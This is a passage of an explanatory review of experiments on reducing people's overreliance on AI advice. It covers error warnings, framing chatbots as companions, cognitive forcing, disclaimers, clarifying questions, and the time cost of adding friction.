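Hedges can help by prompting people to search. Designers can also leave the chatbot's answer unchanged and try to change people's behaviour, by warning them, slowing them down or making them give their own answer first. These methods don't require an estimate of the model's uncertainty, but they may make people equally wary of right and wrong answers.

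### Warnings

Vicente and Matute's earlier experiments showed that people can keep making a biased classifier's error after they stop seeing its suggestions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a warning prevents this. Participants again sorted pictures of imaginary tissue samples, first with the classifier's suggestions and then alone. The classifier was wrong about every sample with one mix of dark and light cells, and these samples made up a sixth of the total.

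In the second and third experiments, some participants first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples that the classifier got wrong.

| | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
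| Experiment 3: no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warning worked well in Experiment 2, but in Experiment 3 it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Whether or not they were warned, people with the AI made about eight times as many of these errors as people without it. 85% of the warned participants said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so knowing that the AI made mistakes did not stop people from following it.

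Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in Experiment 3 reduced the bias that remained after the AI was turned off, because only the unwarned group then did clearly worse than people who had never used it. However, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15% against 24%) could be due to chance. Experiment 2 makes a modest lasting benefit plausible, but Experiment 3 doesn't establish it.

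Vicente and Matute's first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of stating the AI's accuracy. Students who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the critical samples while using it, compared with 20% for students who read that 80% were correct and 29% for students who read neither. They therefore recommend emphasising the errors. However, the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence for stating an error rate than for stating it in a particular way.

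People without the AI rarely made mistakes on this task, so anyone who doubted a suggestion could check it by looking at the picture. A warning will probably help less when people can't check the answer so easily.

### Machine, tool or companion

Changing what people think a chatbot is might also make them more careful. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed three groups of American adults a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. The 604 participants also answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the fictitious chatbot from Kim and colleagues' experiment. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

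The companion video made people more likely to credit language models with capacities such as having intentions, but it had no clear effect on how often they agreed with Theta. People who saw it agreed 77% of the time, compared with 76% for those who saw no video, 75% for the machine video and 74% for the tool video. In an earlier experiment with 470 people, those who saw the companion video trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). Seeing a chatbot as more like a person therefore doesn't necessarily mean relying on it more for facts, though one short video is a weak test of what months of advertising, or of conversation with a "companion", might do.

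People who watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all four groups. Chen and colleagues suggest the video made people more vigilant. But half of the self-contradictory answers in this experiment were right, so being wary of contradictions would not have helped people spot the wrong ones.

### Answer first, wait or ask

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which wasn't a chatbot, made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

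Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forms of cognitive forcing:

- **Answer first:** they made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. The hope was that they would form their own idea in the meantime and test the suggestion against it.
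- **Ask:** they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The three forms had similar effects, so the table combines them. It shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |

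Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong. But people given cognitive forcing still did much worse on those meals than people without AI, and their accuracy across all meals hardly changed.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the differences in ratings were fairly small. People found the systems with cognitive forcing more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but no more mentally demanding. They trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Paid participants in a 15-minute study may be more patient than someone at home who has to wait 30 seconds for every answer and can easily switch to another chatbot.

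Cognitive forcing may mostly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence for this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised these people's accuracy on the whole task, which included finding the best substitute, from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%. On picking the ingredient to remove, however, the two groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

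### Three interventions for language models

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three interventions. Each of 400 participants answered two hard questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had deliberately made much of the advice wrong.

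One group saw the advice unaltered. Another saw it followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw it with the model's less probable words highlighted. The last group got an "implicit answer", which argued for an option without naming it or gave the steps of an estimate without the final calculation.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. Their main measure was

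appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed.

A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. A higher ratio isn't always better for the user. Someone who follows 60% of good advice and 30% of bad advice has a ratio of 2, and someone who follows 30% and 10% has a ratio of 3. If the chatbot is usually right, the second person will miss many more right answers, so it is important to look at both shares as well as the ratio.

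On the law school questions, only the disclaimer clearly raised the ratio, and people who saw it had less overreliance and less underreliance. Highlighting and implicit answers made people less likely to follow bad advice. They also seemed to make people less likely to follow good advice, though that effect could be due to chance. In the jar task, none of the interventions improved the ratio. Implicit answers helped people resist bad estimates, but when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, implicit answers also made people ignore more good estimates. Implicit answers also took significantly longer to use.

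The evidence that one sentence works better than more elaborate designs is a single favourable result among several comparisons, and it didn't carry over to the jars. No intervention clearly changed how accurate people's final answers were, although there was plenty of room for improvement. On the law school questions, participants got 36% right alone and 46% with advice, but would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the chatbot's.

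All four groups also had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The experiment therefore measured what the interventions add to answering first. They might have a larger effect on people who see the chatbot's answer immediately.

### What deployed chatbots do

Bo and colleagues used the same disclaimer on every answer to imitate those on chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their results provide some evidence that a disclaimer can help, but theirs appeared inside the advice and participants saw it only a few times. They acknowledge that regular users may learn to ignore a fixed warning, as hospital staff can learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. In Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health claims, a small warning icon did not reduce trust.

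Chatbots also increasingly ask the user questions before answering. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's help page for its deep research feature and Anthropic's instructions for developers who build AI agents, both consulted in September 2026. Clarifying questions interrupt the user, as cognitive forcing does, but they are meant to find out what the user wants, not to make the user work out an answer.

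Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of clarifying questions on 180 people who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each plan. Everyone received one plan that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. For example, a plan might let someone install the lock themselves, as they wanted, but include a two-week delivery when the instructions required installation within a week.

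| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people more willing to accept both kinds of plan, by similar amounts, but did not clearly make them worse at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable because the plans suited people better. People asked for changes based on personal preference in 11% of plans, down from 19%.

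More worryingly, people accepted 60% of faulty plans when the fault was in a part the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Someone who has just answered a question about installation may feel that installation is settled. People who answered questions also felt less need to double-check, although they reported no more trust in the chatbot overall.

These faults were easier to find than most because the requirements stayed on screen beside the plan. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a false fact, so Zheng and colleagues left false facts out of the main experiment. Clarifying questions may well produce better answers, but these results are no reason to expect them to reduce overreliance.

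### Interrupting only careless users

If a chatbot could detect when someone was relying on it carelessly, it could limit warnings, delays and prompts to those moments. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for signs of careless reliance in people's clicks, scrolling and pasting. They split recordings of 77 people into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar windows and looked for groups associated with high or low overreliance. In the ranking task, for example, people who overrelied went back to the chatbot for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. Others read its reply once and then ranked the items themselves.

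Liu and colleagues propose a response to each pattern. When someone pastes a lot of text, the system could highlight names and numbers to check. When someone starts prompting without reading the task, it could ask them to confirm their goals. It could also limit how fast people scroll. The researchers have not tested any of these ideas on users, and they say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

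Even accurate detection of careless behaviour would not reveal whether the chatbot's answer was wrong. Someone who quickly pastes a correct paragraph, perhaps because they know the subject well, would get the same interruption as someone who pastes a false one.

In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose adding friction by having several AI agents show the user their disagreements, with one acting as devil's advocate, so that the user has to judge between them. They predict that this will "forcibly" awaken analytical thinking, but they present only a theory and a research agenda, with no test on users. The closest evidence is a small experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which adding an argument against each answer made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

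### When is friction worth the cost?

Friction takes time on every answer, but it can correct only the wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the balance. Their AI was right about three-quarters of the meals. For overall accuracy to have stayed almost the same, people's accuracy when the AI was *right* must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. Cognitive forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the gain and loss are equal when

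19(1 − *p*) = 5*p*,

which gives *p* = 19/24, or about 0.79. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, cognitive forcing would gain about one right answer in every 100 questions and lose almost five.

The estimated loss of five points is imprecise, and the true loss could be zero. In that case forcing would never make people less accurate, but it would still take time. A 30-second delay on each of 100 answers adds 50 minutes. That is about ten minutes for each extra right answer if a quarter of the answers are wrong, and more than 50 minutes if only 5% are wrong.

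Fifty minutes is little time to spend avoiding a poisonous salt substitute, but a lot to spend getting a film question right. Slowing people down on every answer is therefore hard to justify for a chatbot that is usually right, but doing so on a few high-stakes questions could be worthwhile even if the chatbot is rarely wrong. The system would have to recognise those questions, which may be easier than recognising its own mistakes. Sending people to a reliable source might also work better than making them wait, since waiting doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

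In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and immediate feedback made people reject more faulty advice without rejecting more good advice. This worked better than most of these interventions, but a chatbot can't usually offer such payment or feedback because it would need to know the right answer.

The calculation also gives no value to thinking when the chatbot is right, although students often benefit from it. Students who practised mathematics with ChatGPT did worse in a later exam taken without it, so trying a problem first may help a student even if the chatbot would have solved it correctly. Someone who only wants the answer has much less to gain from the delay.
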